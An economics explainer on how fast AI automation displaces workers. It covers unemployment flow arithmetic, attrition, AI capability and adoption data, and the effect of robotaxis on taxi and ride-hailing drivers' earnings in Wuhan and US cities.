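# Job displacement and reallocation under rapid AI automation

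## Tasks, jobs and the flow of workers between them

Job displacement is the loss of work, hours or job openings because machines do tasks that people did. Reallocation is the movement of workers into other jobs, occupations or industries. Economies have gone through both many times, often over decades. Much of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and work is about whether there will be enough jobs in the long run, but the transition matters too. AI may take over a large part of an occupation's work within a few years, while a person who loses that work needs months to find another job and sometimes years to learn another trade. If AI displaces workers faster than they can move into other jobs, people will be out of work during the transition, even if there are enough jobs in the long run.

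Four occupations illustrate the problem. Ride-hailing drivers, such as those working through Uber, now compete with self-driving robotaxis. Junior programmers do the simpler coding that AI systems have become good at, and the worry is mostly about people whom firms no longer hire. Translators have worked alongside machines for longer than the other three groups, and many are freelancers, so a fall in demand can lower their price per word. Paralegals do research and prepare documents for lawyers, and their firms could use the time saved to cut staff or to do more work.

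A task is a unit of work within a job, such as reviewing a contract or fixing a software fault. An occupation is a kind of job made up of many tasks, and AI does some of them much better than others. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, also separates a task from each performance of it, because AI takes over a task one performance at a time. For example, a firm may use AI to review some of its contracts and have a person review the rest.

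Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. It does not measure or predict job losses, though people often read it that way. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) uses a measure that compares an occupation's tasks with the abilities described in AI patents. Programmers and financial analysts rank near the top, and construction workers near the bottom. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics released its own exposure ranking in 2026, which combines estimates of what AI could do with records of what people use it for. The ranking places 206 detailed occupations in the highest class, according to the technology news site TechInformed.

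Exposure to AI can be much larger than displacement, as figures for mid-2026 from Korinek and colleagues suggest. They put the exposure of the whole economy at 14 percent, measured as the share of working time that goes to tasks for which people already use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with half weight for use that only assists. But firms use AI on only some performances of each task, about one in ten by their estimate, which leaves 1.4 percent of the economy's work. Part of this is complementary use, where AI helps a worker do the task. Automating use, where AI does the task in place of the worker, makes up about half of the conversations on Claude's website and three quarters of the traffic from other companies' software. This implies that AI does roughly 1 percent of the economy's work outright. The one-in-ten figure is a judgement from business surveys, and Claude's users may not be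 typical, so the 1 percent estimate could be well off, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten before exposure became a fair guide to displacement.

### Four forms of displacement

Layoffs are the most familiar form of job displacement and the one official statistics are designed to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines a displaced worker as someone aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. Its *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports 7.4 million displaced workers for 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. About two thirds of the 7.4 million had work again by January 2026. These figures do not separate job losses caused by AI from those with other causes.

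Employers can also displace workers by posting fewer vacancies. If a software firm that used to hire ten graduates a year now hires two, nobody has lost a job, and the eight graduates it no longer hires appear in no count of displaced workers. Reduced hiring can cause a lot of displacement on its own. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a small labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When the AI cost as much as a human worker and firms dismissed nobody, unemployment still rose by 9.2 percentage points, entirely through reduced hiring. When the AI cost 70 percent of the human wage, layoffs accounted for 59 percent of the jobs lost. These figures come from a simulated market and tell us little about the size of the effect in a real one, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

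When demand for some kind of work falls, employers can lower wages or employ fewer people. Which they do depends on wage rigidity, meaning how slowly wages fall when demand for workers falls. According to evidence collected by Korinek and colleagues, people who keep their jobs rarely take a nominal pay cut, and firms typically reset base pay only about once a year, but the wages of new hires move almost one for one with productivity. Salaried staff should therefore experience displacement mainly as lost jobs and fewer openings. Freelancers are in effect hired afresh for each assignment, so they should experience it first as lower prices for their work.

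The last form of displacement is a loss of hours. A ride-hailing driver who waits twice as long between trips has lost much of the work but still has the job. The unemployment rate doesn't capture this loss because anyone who works even a few hours a week counts as employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported that 5.3 million Americans worked part-time in December 2025 although they wanted full-time work. That number also has many causes, but it shows how many employed people can be short of work.

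### Unemployment as a pool

A separation occurs when a worker quits, retires or is laid off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) records 5.2 million separations in the US in October 2026, including 3.3 million quits and 1.6 million layoffs and discharges. Employers hired 5.4 million people that month.

Some people who leave a job go straight to another, some leave the labor force, and some become unemployed and look for work. *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) describes unemployment as a stock that people continually enter and leave. The job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find a job in a month, measures how quickly they leave unemployment for work.

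Korinek and colleagues put numbers on the pool for the US in normal times. Each month 0.92 percent of employed people leave a job and enter the pool, and 23 percent of the people in the pool find work. Take a labour force of 100,000, with 96,200 in work and 3,800 in the pool. About 885 people enter each month and about 875 leave, which is a balance, give or take rounding. If the pool somehow grew to 5,000, the outflow would rise to 1,150 a month while the inflow stayed near 875, and the pool would shrink again. So it settles where the two flows match:

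pool as a share of the labour force = inflow rate ÷ (inflow rate + job-finding rate) = 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 23) ≈ 3.8 percent.

The paper's inflow rate was chosen to fit the size of the pool, so the match alone proves nothing, but actual flows are close. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026) shows that 1.56 million of 163.2 million employed people (0.96 percent) became unemployed that month, and 1.87 million of 7.1 million unemployed people (26 percent) found work. The unemployment rate was 4 percent the following month, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026).

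People also move between unemployment and being outside the labour force. In October, 1.81 million people who had been neither working nor looking for work, such as students, parents and retired people, started looking, and 1.56 million unemployed people stopped. This complicates using the unemployment rate to measure displacement, because the rate falls when a displaced worker gives up looking as well as when that worker finds a job.

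Suppose AI displaces 6 percent of the labour force, or 6,000 of the 100,000 people, and that all of them look for other work and can eventually find it. If this happens over ten years, an extra 50 people become unemployed each month, or 0.05 percent of the labour force. Since 23 percent of the unemployed pool leaves each month, the pool grows by about 217 people before the extra outflow also reaches 50. Unemployment rises by about 0.2 percentage points, which few people would notice. If the same displacement happens over two years, the extra inflow is 250 people a month, and the pool needs about 1,090 extra people before the flows balance. Unemployment then rises by about 1.1 points. If the displaced workers also find jobs at only half the normal rate, the rise is about 2 points.

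In this example, a job-finding rate of 23 percent a month means the average search lasts a little over four months, so total time out of work is about 26,000 person-months whether the 6,000 workers start searching gradually or all at once. Similarly, in the model of *Too fast to adjust* (2026), where AI adoption follows an S-shaped curve, faster adoption raises the peak flow of displaced workers in proportion but doesn't change the eventual number. If the job-finding rate stays constant, a faster transition therefore concentrates the same total unemployment in fewer years. It increases the total only if the job-finding rate falls when many people search at once.

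When AI displaces many workers at once, each plausibly takes longer to find a new job. A laid-off programmer competes with other laid-off programmers for the jobs that programmers can do, and the jobs in other fields may not exist yet. Korinek and colleagues build this into their two faster scenarios by making it harder for office workers to move into other kinds of work, but they say nobody can estimate the effect precisely, since AI has not yet displaced a significant share of workers. They also asked 10,980 US adults how long a worker displaced by AI would take to find a job in a new occupation. The median answer was about eight months, close to what a halved job-finding rate implies. This result deserves little weight because it reflects the expectations of people with no special knowledge.

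In the example, the job-finding rate halves only for displaced workers. If it halved for everyone, people who become unemployed for ordinary reasons would also take longer to find work, and unemployment would rise toward about 7 percent even without displacement. Adding the two-year displacement would take it to about 9 percent. The job-finding rate therefore affects unemployment much more than any plausible rate of AI layoffs.

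The recent rise in US unemployment has come mainly from unemployed people finding jobs more slowly. Borovičková and Macaluso, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that the job-finding rate has declined since 2023 while the flow from jobs into unemployment has stayed low. This is unusual, since layoffs normally jump when unemployment rises. The job-finding rate fell most for people from occupations with high AI exposure, which is consistent with AI leading employers to post fewer vacancies. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso attribute at most about a third of the decline to people with stable work histories in exposed occupations, and roughly half to workers with low exposure. Most of the decline therefore probably has causes other than AI.

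### Attrition

Employers who need fewer workers can choose not to replace those who leave. This is called attrition, and it can shrink an occupation quickly without layoffs.

In an occupation of 100,000 people where 8 percent leave each year, employers must hire 8,000 newcomers a year to keep employment constant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as leaving when they move to a different occupation or exit the labour force, for example by retiring, so a paralegal who moves from one law firm to another is not included. If AI reduces the number of workers needed by 8 percent a year, employers can make the whole reduction by not hiring, without laying anyone off. After five years, about 66,000 people remain, a third fewer than at the start, and some 40,000 people who would otherwise have entered the occupation have had to go elsewhere.

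Even a mild decline in the need for workers sharply reduces openings for newcomers. If the need falls by 3 percent a year, annual hiring drops by more than a third, from 8,000 to 5,000. Layoffs begin only when the need falls faster than people leave. If it falls by 15 percent a year, employers would hire nobody and still lay off about 7,000 people in the first year.

In most occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers who leave create many more openings than growth does. The Bureau projects little or no change in the number of paralegals from 2024 to 2034, for example, but it still expects about 39,300 openings a year, most of them to replace workers who leave. A fall in replacement hiring could therefore remove many openings. A law firm could reduce its number of paralegals by leaving some of these positions unfilled.

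The yearly loss of 8 percent can shrink, however, because people quit less when other jobs are hard to find. Korinek and colleagues estimate that a little over half of quits respond to job prospects. If the chance of finding a job halved, quits would fall by more than a quarter. In the occupation above, that would cut the yearly loss from 8 percent to about 6, although retirements would presumably respond less. Workers who see their field shrinking hold on to their jobs, so employers who were counting on attrition turn to layoffs sooner.

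## What sets the speed at which AI takes over work

AI displaces workers through a series of steps. First, an AI system has to be able to do a task reliably and cheaply enough to be worth using. Firms then have to buy the system and reorganise work around it. Hiring or hours usually fall only after that, though some employers cut them early because they expect the other steps to follow. In 2026 the first step is moving much faster than the others.

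### What AI can do, and how reliably

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability with a "time horizon." Its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes them. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

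METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Another year of doubling every 3.6 months would multiply the horizon by ten, to about seven working weeks.

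METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee gets much more done in the same time. The tasks also come with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, unlike most work. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do three days of an employee's work. AI does worse when success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by trial and error because a computer can check each answer. This is one reason to expect AI to take over programming tasks earlier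 than negotiating with clients.

Employers also need AI to succeed more than half the time. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the AI succeeds half the time and the person redoes the failures, the task takes 80 minutes of human time on average, which saves a third. At a success rate of 80 percent it takes 44 minutes, which saves almost two thirds. But if checking takes an hour, an AI that succeeds half the time saves no time. Liability increases checking time, because a firm that has to pay for mistakes will check everything.

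OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the AI agents that the company's own researchers use. The agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from the same data that forecasters greatly overrate AI. Naam infers from benchmark scores that the best models of September should have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, and finds that OpenAI's internal figure was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes.

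The ratio of 133 probably overstates the problem. METR's 27-hour horizon is for a 50 percent success rate, and its 80 percent horizon must be shorter, so Naam's inferred figure looks too high. Real research also includes tasks that nobody could finish. The 12-minute figure matters more for jobs. Agents finish nearly half of the research tasks that take a few hours, but a manager who wants an 80 percent success rate has to give them very short tasks.

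AI failures are partly predictable, though. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of METR's tasks of around that length and always failed another third. A firm that learns which tasks a model reliably solves can hand those over without waiting for its average success rate to improve.

Cost rarely limits the use of AI on short tasks, but it can on long ones. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Few employers would pay that to replace a programmer, though a researcher who spends that much is presumably running many agents at once.

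### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In late 2025, about 18 percent of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so these firms employed 32 percent of workers, though many of those workers may not use it themselves.

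Adoption has grown steadily since then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows adoption rising from 17.3 percent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated that the share was about 41 percent among firms with 250 or more employees.

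The Bureau has changed its question twice, which makes comparisons over longer periods difficult. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about any business function, and the measured share rose from about 10 percent to about 18. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question. The share barely changed, and was 25.0 percent at the start of November.

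Other sources give much higher figures because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a business payments company, showing that 55.9 percent of its customers paid for an AI product in September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, which found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The Census figure is the best guide to American firms as a whole because its sample is nationally representative, but most of those firms are tiny, so it understates how many workers AI could affect.

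A firm may be slow to buy AI because it has promised its clients not to share their documents with outside software, is tied to a supplier for years, or is regulated and needs approval. Competition speeds up buying, since a firm whose rivals have cut their prices cannot wait long. AI is also easier to buy than machinery, because a subscription needs no building work and the firm can cancel it.

### From use to fewer jobs

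Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of them use it in three or fewer business functions. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

To eliminate a whole position, a firm usually has to redesign the work. If AI drafts contracts in minutes but a lawyer still reads every draft, the lawyer's reading time limits how fast contracts get finished. The firm has to connect the AI to its files, decide who checks what, and regroup the remaining tasks into fewer jobs. Sometimes the law prevents this. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) gives the example of court reporters, who rank near the top in AI exposure, although most jurisdictions still require a person to certify each transcript. The report, which OpenAI published, sorts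 occupations by exposure, by the need for a human and by how much demand grows when prices fall. It puts 18 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation in the short term and another 24 percent in occupations that will keep people but may need fewer of them. These shares are rough because an OpenAI model judged human need and demand.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, estimate how far AI use has reached into each occupation. Their measure, observed exposure, starts from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts if a language model could in principle speed it up and if it appears often enough in people's work-related use of Claude. Use that automates a task gets full weight, and use that complements the worker gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. In computer and mathematical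 occupations, AI could in principle help with 94 percent of tasks, while observed exposure was about 33 percent.

The measure has serious limits. It leaves out other companies' AI, and Claude's users are unusually likely to be programmers. It also counts a task as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most workers still do it by hand, which is why Korinek and colleagues had to scale the figure down so much to estimate how much work AI does. Richmond made a similar comparison with data from OpenAI's ChatGPT and also found that actual use was below potential use in every group of occupations. Neither company has good data on what its users do for a living, so both infer occupations from the conversations.

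Few firms report that AI has affected their headcount so far. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Two years earlier, 5.4 percent had reported an increase or a decrease, when only about 5 percent of firms were using AI. Some of those answers must therefore be noise, or come from firms that used AI in ways the survey's narrower question at the time didn't cover. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected a larger effect in future, predicting that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, which attrition could easily absorb.

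Employers can also cut jobs before AI does the work. A manager who expects AI to handle junior tasks next year has a reason to stop hiring juniors now, because dismissing them later would cost more. If the AI can't do the work, the firm can hire again, but people who needed a first job that year have already lost out. Expectations can therefore cause displacement well before it shows up in measures of AI use.

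### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone who will use it, tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off. Economists usually describe it with a logistic curve:

A(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the share of firms that use the technology at time t, L is the share that will eventually use it, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of L, and k sets the speed of adoption. Adoption takes about 4.4 ÷ k years to go from 10 to 90 percent of L, which is about 11 years if k is 0.4 and a little over four years if k is 1. It rises fastest at t₀, at a rate of L × k ÷ 4 a year.

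The Census figures for mid-November 2025 and early October 2026 give a rough value for k. If every firm eventually uses AI, k is about 0.5, half of firms will use it by about the end of 2028, and going from 10 to 90 percent takes nearly nine years. If only half of firms ever use it, k is about 0.7 and adoption is already at its midpoint. Both curves pass through the same two points, so the data so far fit both equally well. METR avoids fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons partly because small differences in early data produce very different end points.

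These curves show the share of firms that use any AI. The share of work that AI does follows a separate curve, and there is hardly any data on it.

### The case for slow adoption and the case for fast adoption

People who expect slow adoption point to the history of electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how it spread through American factories. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors provided only about 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1920. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work. Firms that use AI in two or three functions seem to be at a similar early stage.

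People have taken up AI unusually quickly, however. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas the internet had reached about 20 percent after two years. By November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Firms have also adopted AI about as fast as they expected. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent told the Census Bureau that they would be using it within six months, and a Federal Reserve note (2026) found that adoption at the end of June matched this.

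People have started using AI faster than they started using the computer or the internet, but the reorganisation of work that would remove jobs has barely begun. With electricity, the transition took four decades, partly because factory owners had to buy motors and often put up new buildings. An office adopting AI has to change software, procedures and habits instead. Once a firm has connected AI to its files, it can get a better model overnight through the same subscription. AI agents can also write much of the software that connects them, as programming is what they do best. These are good reasons to expect a much shorter transition this time. But managers still have to learn which jobs to change and persuade people to change them, and a better model doesn't speed up either task.

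### Driving and office work

Automating driving takes physical investment in each city. A robotaxi company needs cars with sensors, depots, chargers, cleaners and staff who can help a stuck vehicle remotely. It also needs detailed knowledge of local roads and, in many places, a permit. This is why Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opens one city at a time. Even after the driving software works, the number of cars limits how much work it can take over. In a city with 20,000 full-time drivers, a company that adds 500 cars a year, each covering two drivers' shifts, replaces 5 percent of the drivers' work a year. That is less than the 8 percent who leave in the attrition example above.

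AI software for office work can spread quickly because copying it costs almost nothing, and firms can rent the computing power to run it from a data centre anywhere. A new model can reach translators, programmers and paralegals in thousands of firms on the day of its release, so displacement could begin in many places at once.

People can start using AI in a job earlier when they can catch its errors before those errors do harm. A person can check a draft contract before anyone relies on it, so an office can start using AI that often fails. A driving error takes effect immediately, and human drivers are hard to match, with about one death per 80 million miles on American roads. A company can't remove the driver until its system is at least comparably safe, and developers spent well over a decade getting there. But giving rides is nearly the whole of a driver's job, so once the car can do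 it alone, there is little left to reorganise and each new car takes work from drivers straight away.

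## How robotaxis affect ride-hailing drivers

Most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed. They supply the car, choose their own hours and earn money only from the trips an app offers them. When a passenger takes a robotaxi instead, some driver waits longer for the next trip and loses income without being laid off. In the US, drivers who lose income this way usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

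A driver's hourly income before costs is the number of trips per hour times the pay per trip. For example, a driver who makes two trips an hour at $12 each earns $24. If robotaxis take 15 percent of all trips and every driver keeps working the same hours, the average falls to 1.7 trips and $20.40. Car payments and insurance don't fall with the number of trips, so take-home income drops by a larger percentage. With $8 an hour in such costs, it falls from $16 to $12.40, a loss of 22.5 percent.

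Some drivers then leave. In a city with 10,000 full-time drivers, once 1,500 have gone, each remaining driver again gets two trips an hour. Hourly income returns to $24, but the 1,500 who left have lost their driving income. Many of them will deliver food or drive in a neighbouring city, where the added competition slightly lowers pay for the people already doing that work. The drivers with the best alternatives tend to leave first, so those who stay through the worst months often have no other good options.

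Hourly income can be a poor guide to how much work has disappeared. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) simulates a market in which drivers join or leave depending on what they earn. Under a moderate minimum wage, with no cap on the number of drivers, the number of drivers nearly doubled, from 85 to 166, while hourly income fell only slightly, from €12.50 to €12.20. Robotaxis should instead reduce the number of drivers. A few years after they arrive, there might be far fewer drivers, earning about as much per hour as before.

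### The evidence from Wuhan

The most direct evidence on drivers' incomes comes from Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service. Yu et al. collected over 200,000 daily observations of Wuhan taxi drivers' income. They estimated the short-run effect of robotaxis with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. For example, if affected drivers' daily income fell from 400 to 340 yuan while similar unaffected drivers' income fell from 400 to 380, the estimated effect of robotaxis would be a loss of 40 yuan a day. The estimate is valid only if both groups' incomes would have changed by the same amount without robotaxis.

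Yu et al. found that robotaxis cut taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9 percent, probably because fewer people wanted taxis. Their survey of drivers also found that robotaxis led them to work longer hours, feel more stress, like their jobs less and look for other work. If hours rose, hourly income must have fallen by a larger percentage than daily income. If drivers worked 5 percent more hours, for instance, their hourly income would have fallen by about 15 percent.

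This result is for traditional taxi drivers and may not carry over exactly to ride-hailing. Chinese taxi drivers typically pay a cab company a fixed fee for the car, which makes it costly to cut back or quit. Ride-hailing drivers can stop more easily, so I expect robotaxis to reduce their numbers more, and their incomes less, than those of taxi drivers.

The estimate also looks large for the whole city. An Apollo Go car in Wuhan gives about 20 rides a day at its peak, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so even 1,000 cars would give only 20,000 rides a day. Wuhan had about 24,000 cab drivers (Fortune, 2024). If each made 20 trips a day, robotaxis would replace about 4 percent of their trips, and less if some of those passengers would have used ride-hailing. A 10.9 percent loss is plausible for drivers who work where the robotaxis run, or if competition also lowered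 what taxis earn per trip, but it's harder to explain by lost trips across the city.

### The evidence from American cities

*Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, by Gridwise, whose app helps gig drivers track their earnings, compares five American cities that have robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the rest of the country over the two years to the second quarter of 2026. The share of the fare that platforms such as Uber keep fell by 17.6 percent in the five cities and rose by 6.9 percent elsewhere. Bonus pay in the five cities nearly tripled, from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, although other incentive pay fell from $0.41 to $0.18.

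Drivers in San Francisco, where Waymo has its largest fleet, earned 16 percent more per quarter than two years earlier. The median price passengers paid stayed at $16.95, but the platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 a trip to $1.64. In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The platforms' share of the fare fell by only 3.3 percent there.

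One explanation is that platforms facing robotaxis give up some of their own income to keep drivers, which softens the effect on drivers. They can't do this for long, because they have only $1.64 a trip left in San Francisco. The 16 percent rise may also come partly from drivers leaving, since those who remain can each earn more while drivers as a group earn less.

Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from that of other changes in these markets. Waymo chose its cities for reasons that may also affect drivers' pay, such as a strong local economy, and local rules on pay and insurance differ too. The data show that robotaxis haven't caused a collapse in the earnings of people who still drive, but we can learn much less from the data about people who stopped.

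### How fast the fleets have grown

In May 2024 Waymo announced that it was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. By March 2026 it was giving 500,000, according to The American Bazaar (2026), so weekly rides had doubled about every seven months. Quartz reported in early 2026 that Waymo expected to pass one million a week by the end of the year.

Growth in California has since slowed. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, which was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent more than in April. These figures come from *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which analysed data from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's regulator of paid rides.

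*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a breakdown of the fleet at the start of September. San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, out of at least 3,800 nationwide. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the whole fleet was giving about 650,000 rides a week, well short of a million.

CBS News counted five Waymo cities in late 2025, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports 15 in November 2026. The number of cars has grown more slowly. A June recall of one generation of Waymo's driving system covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator. Recalls in November covered 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo therefore added at most about 600 cars across all its cities in five months.

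### How many drivers' trips a fleet replaces

Uber and its rival Lyft don't regularly publish trips by city, so Waymo's market share is uncertain. But a rough calculation can show how much work a fleet takes from drivers:

full-time drivers replaced = cars × rides per car per week × share of rides taken from human drivers ÷ trips per driver per week

The September figures for California imply up to 24 rides per car per day, or about 170 a week. A full-time driver making two trips an hour for 40 hours a week would complete 80. If every robotaxi ride replaces a trip with a human driver, each car does the work of about two full-time drivers, and Waymo's California fleet does the work of about 4,500. If three in ten passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, the number falls to about 3,100.

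The result depends heavily on how many trips drivers make per hour. At 1.5 trips instead of two, the upper estimate for California rises from 4,500 to about 6,000. Many drivers work part-time, so the number of people who lose income is much larger than the number of full-time equivalents.

In the city with 10,000 full-time drivers, 1,000 robotaxis would replace about 1,500 drivers if seven in ten of the robotaxis' rides came from human drivers, which is the 15 percent loss in the example above. Waymo has recently added at most 120 cars a month nationwide. At that pace, it would need more than eight months to add 1,000, even if it sent them all to one city. Many people drive for only a few months, so at that speed much of the adjustment could happen through fewer people signing up.

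### Regulators and breakdowns

Safety problems have interrupted the rollout several times. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and began using them again at the end of July. Weekly rides in California averaged 288,000 in July and August, 13 percent below April's peak, and then recovered in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the freeway pause, though summer demand may also have been weak. Even if the pause caused the whole dip, it returned at most about 42,000 trips a week to drivers across the state.

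There were further incidents in November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, until the company shows that its cars can handle such situations. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other cities too.

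The company also filed two recalls that month. One concerns how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerns how they respond to officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software. The recalled cars stay on the road, but Waymo's interim remedy for the freeway problem is to keep them off freeways, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Drivers get back some airport runs and other long trips, which tend to pay well, while robotaxis still compete for short trips in town.

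Regulators have also sped up the rollout. The California Public Utilities Commission approved a much larger service area in the state on 14 August 2026, and Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas in late October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *A Comparative Study of Robotaxi Implementation in San Francisco and Wuhan* (Lin, Dong and Tang, 2025) found that Apollo Go had grown faster in Wuhan than Waymo had in San Francisco, and concluded that government policy mattered more than technology.

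Apollo Go's longest interruption followed a system failure on 31 March 2026, when many of its cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads. Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day. FintecDaily reports that passengers could order rides again from early August, but only in outer districts, and some still waited a long time for a car. China had meanwhile stopped issuing robotaxi permits and resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

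The suspension provides a way to check Yu et al.'s estimate that robotaxis cut taxi income by 10.9 percent. If the estimate is right, income should have risen by about 12 percent once the robotaxis were gone. A much smaller rise would suggest that the estimate included the effect of something else, or that drivers had returned to the roads and split the extra trips.

Politics may limit the rollout as well. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested in 2024, and city officials responded by telling Baidu to stop publicising its robotaxi figures, according to *(Robots) serve the people*. The officials supported the technology but feared unrest.

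### Could robotaxis create more work for drivers?

Robotaxis could make rides cheaper, and cheaper rides attract more passengers. Yicai Global's *Didi, T3 Go, and CaoCao Mobility Race to Scale China Robotaxi Services* quotes an analyst who expects robotaxis to cost 50 to 80 percent less to run per kilometre than ordinary ride-hailing in China. How much the market grows depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in trips when the price falls by one percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 20 percent price cut would increase trips by 30 percent.

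Human drivers benefit only if they get some of the extra trips. Suppose weekly trips in the city with 10,000 drivers rise from 800,000 to 1,040,000. If robotaxis carry 400,000 of them, human drivers are left with 640,000, a fifth fewer than before, and each trip probably pays less.

The best case for drivers is a mixed network, in which the platform sends a robotaxi when conditions suit it and a human driver when they don't. Zhang Bo, who runs the self-driving unit of the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, argues for such a network, according to Caixin Global (2026). Drivers would get the trips in bad weather and at the busiest times, when a robotaxi company may not have enough cars. But Waymo doesn't seem short of cars on average. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before.

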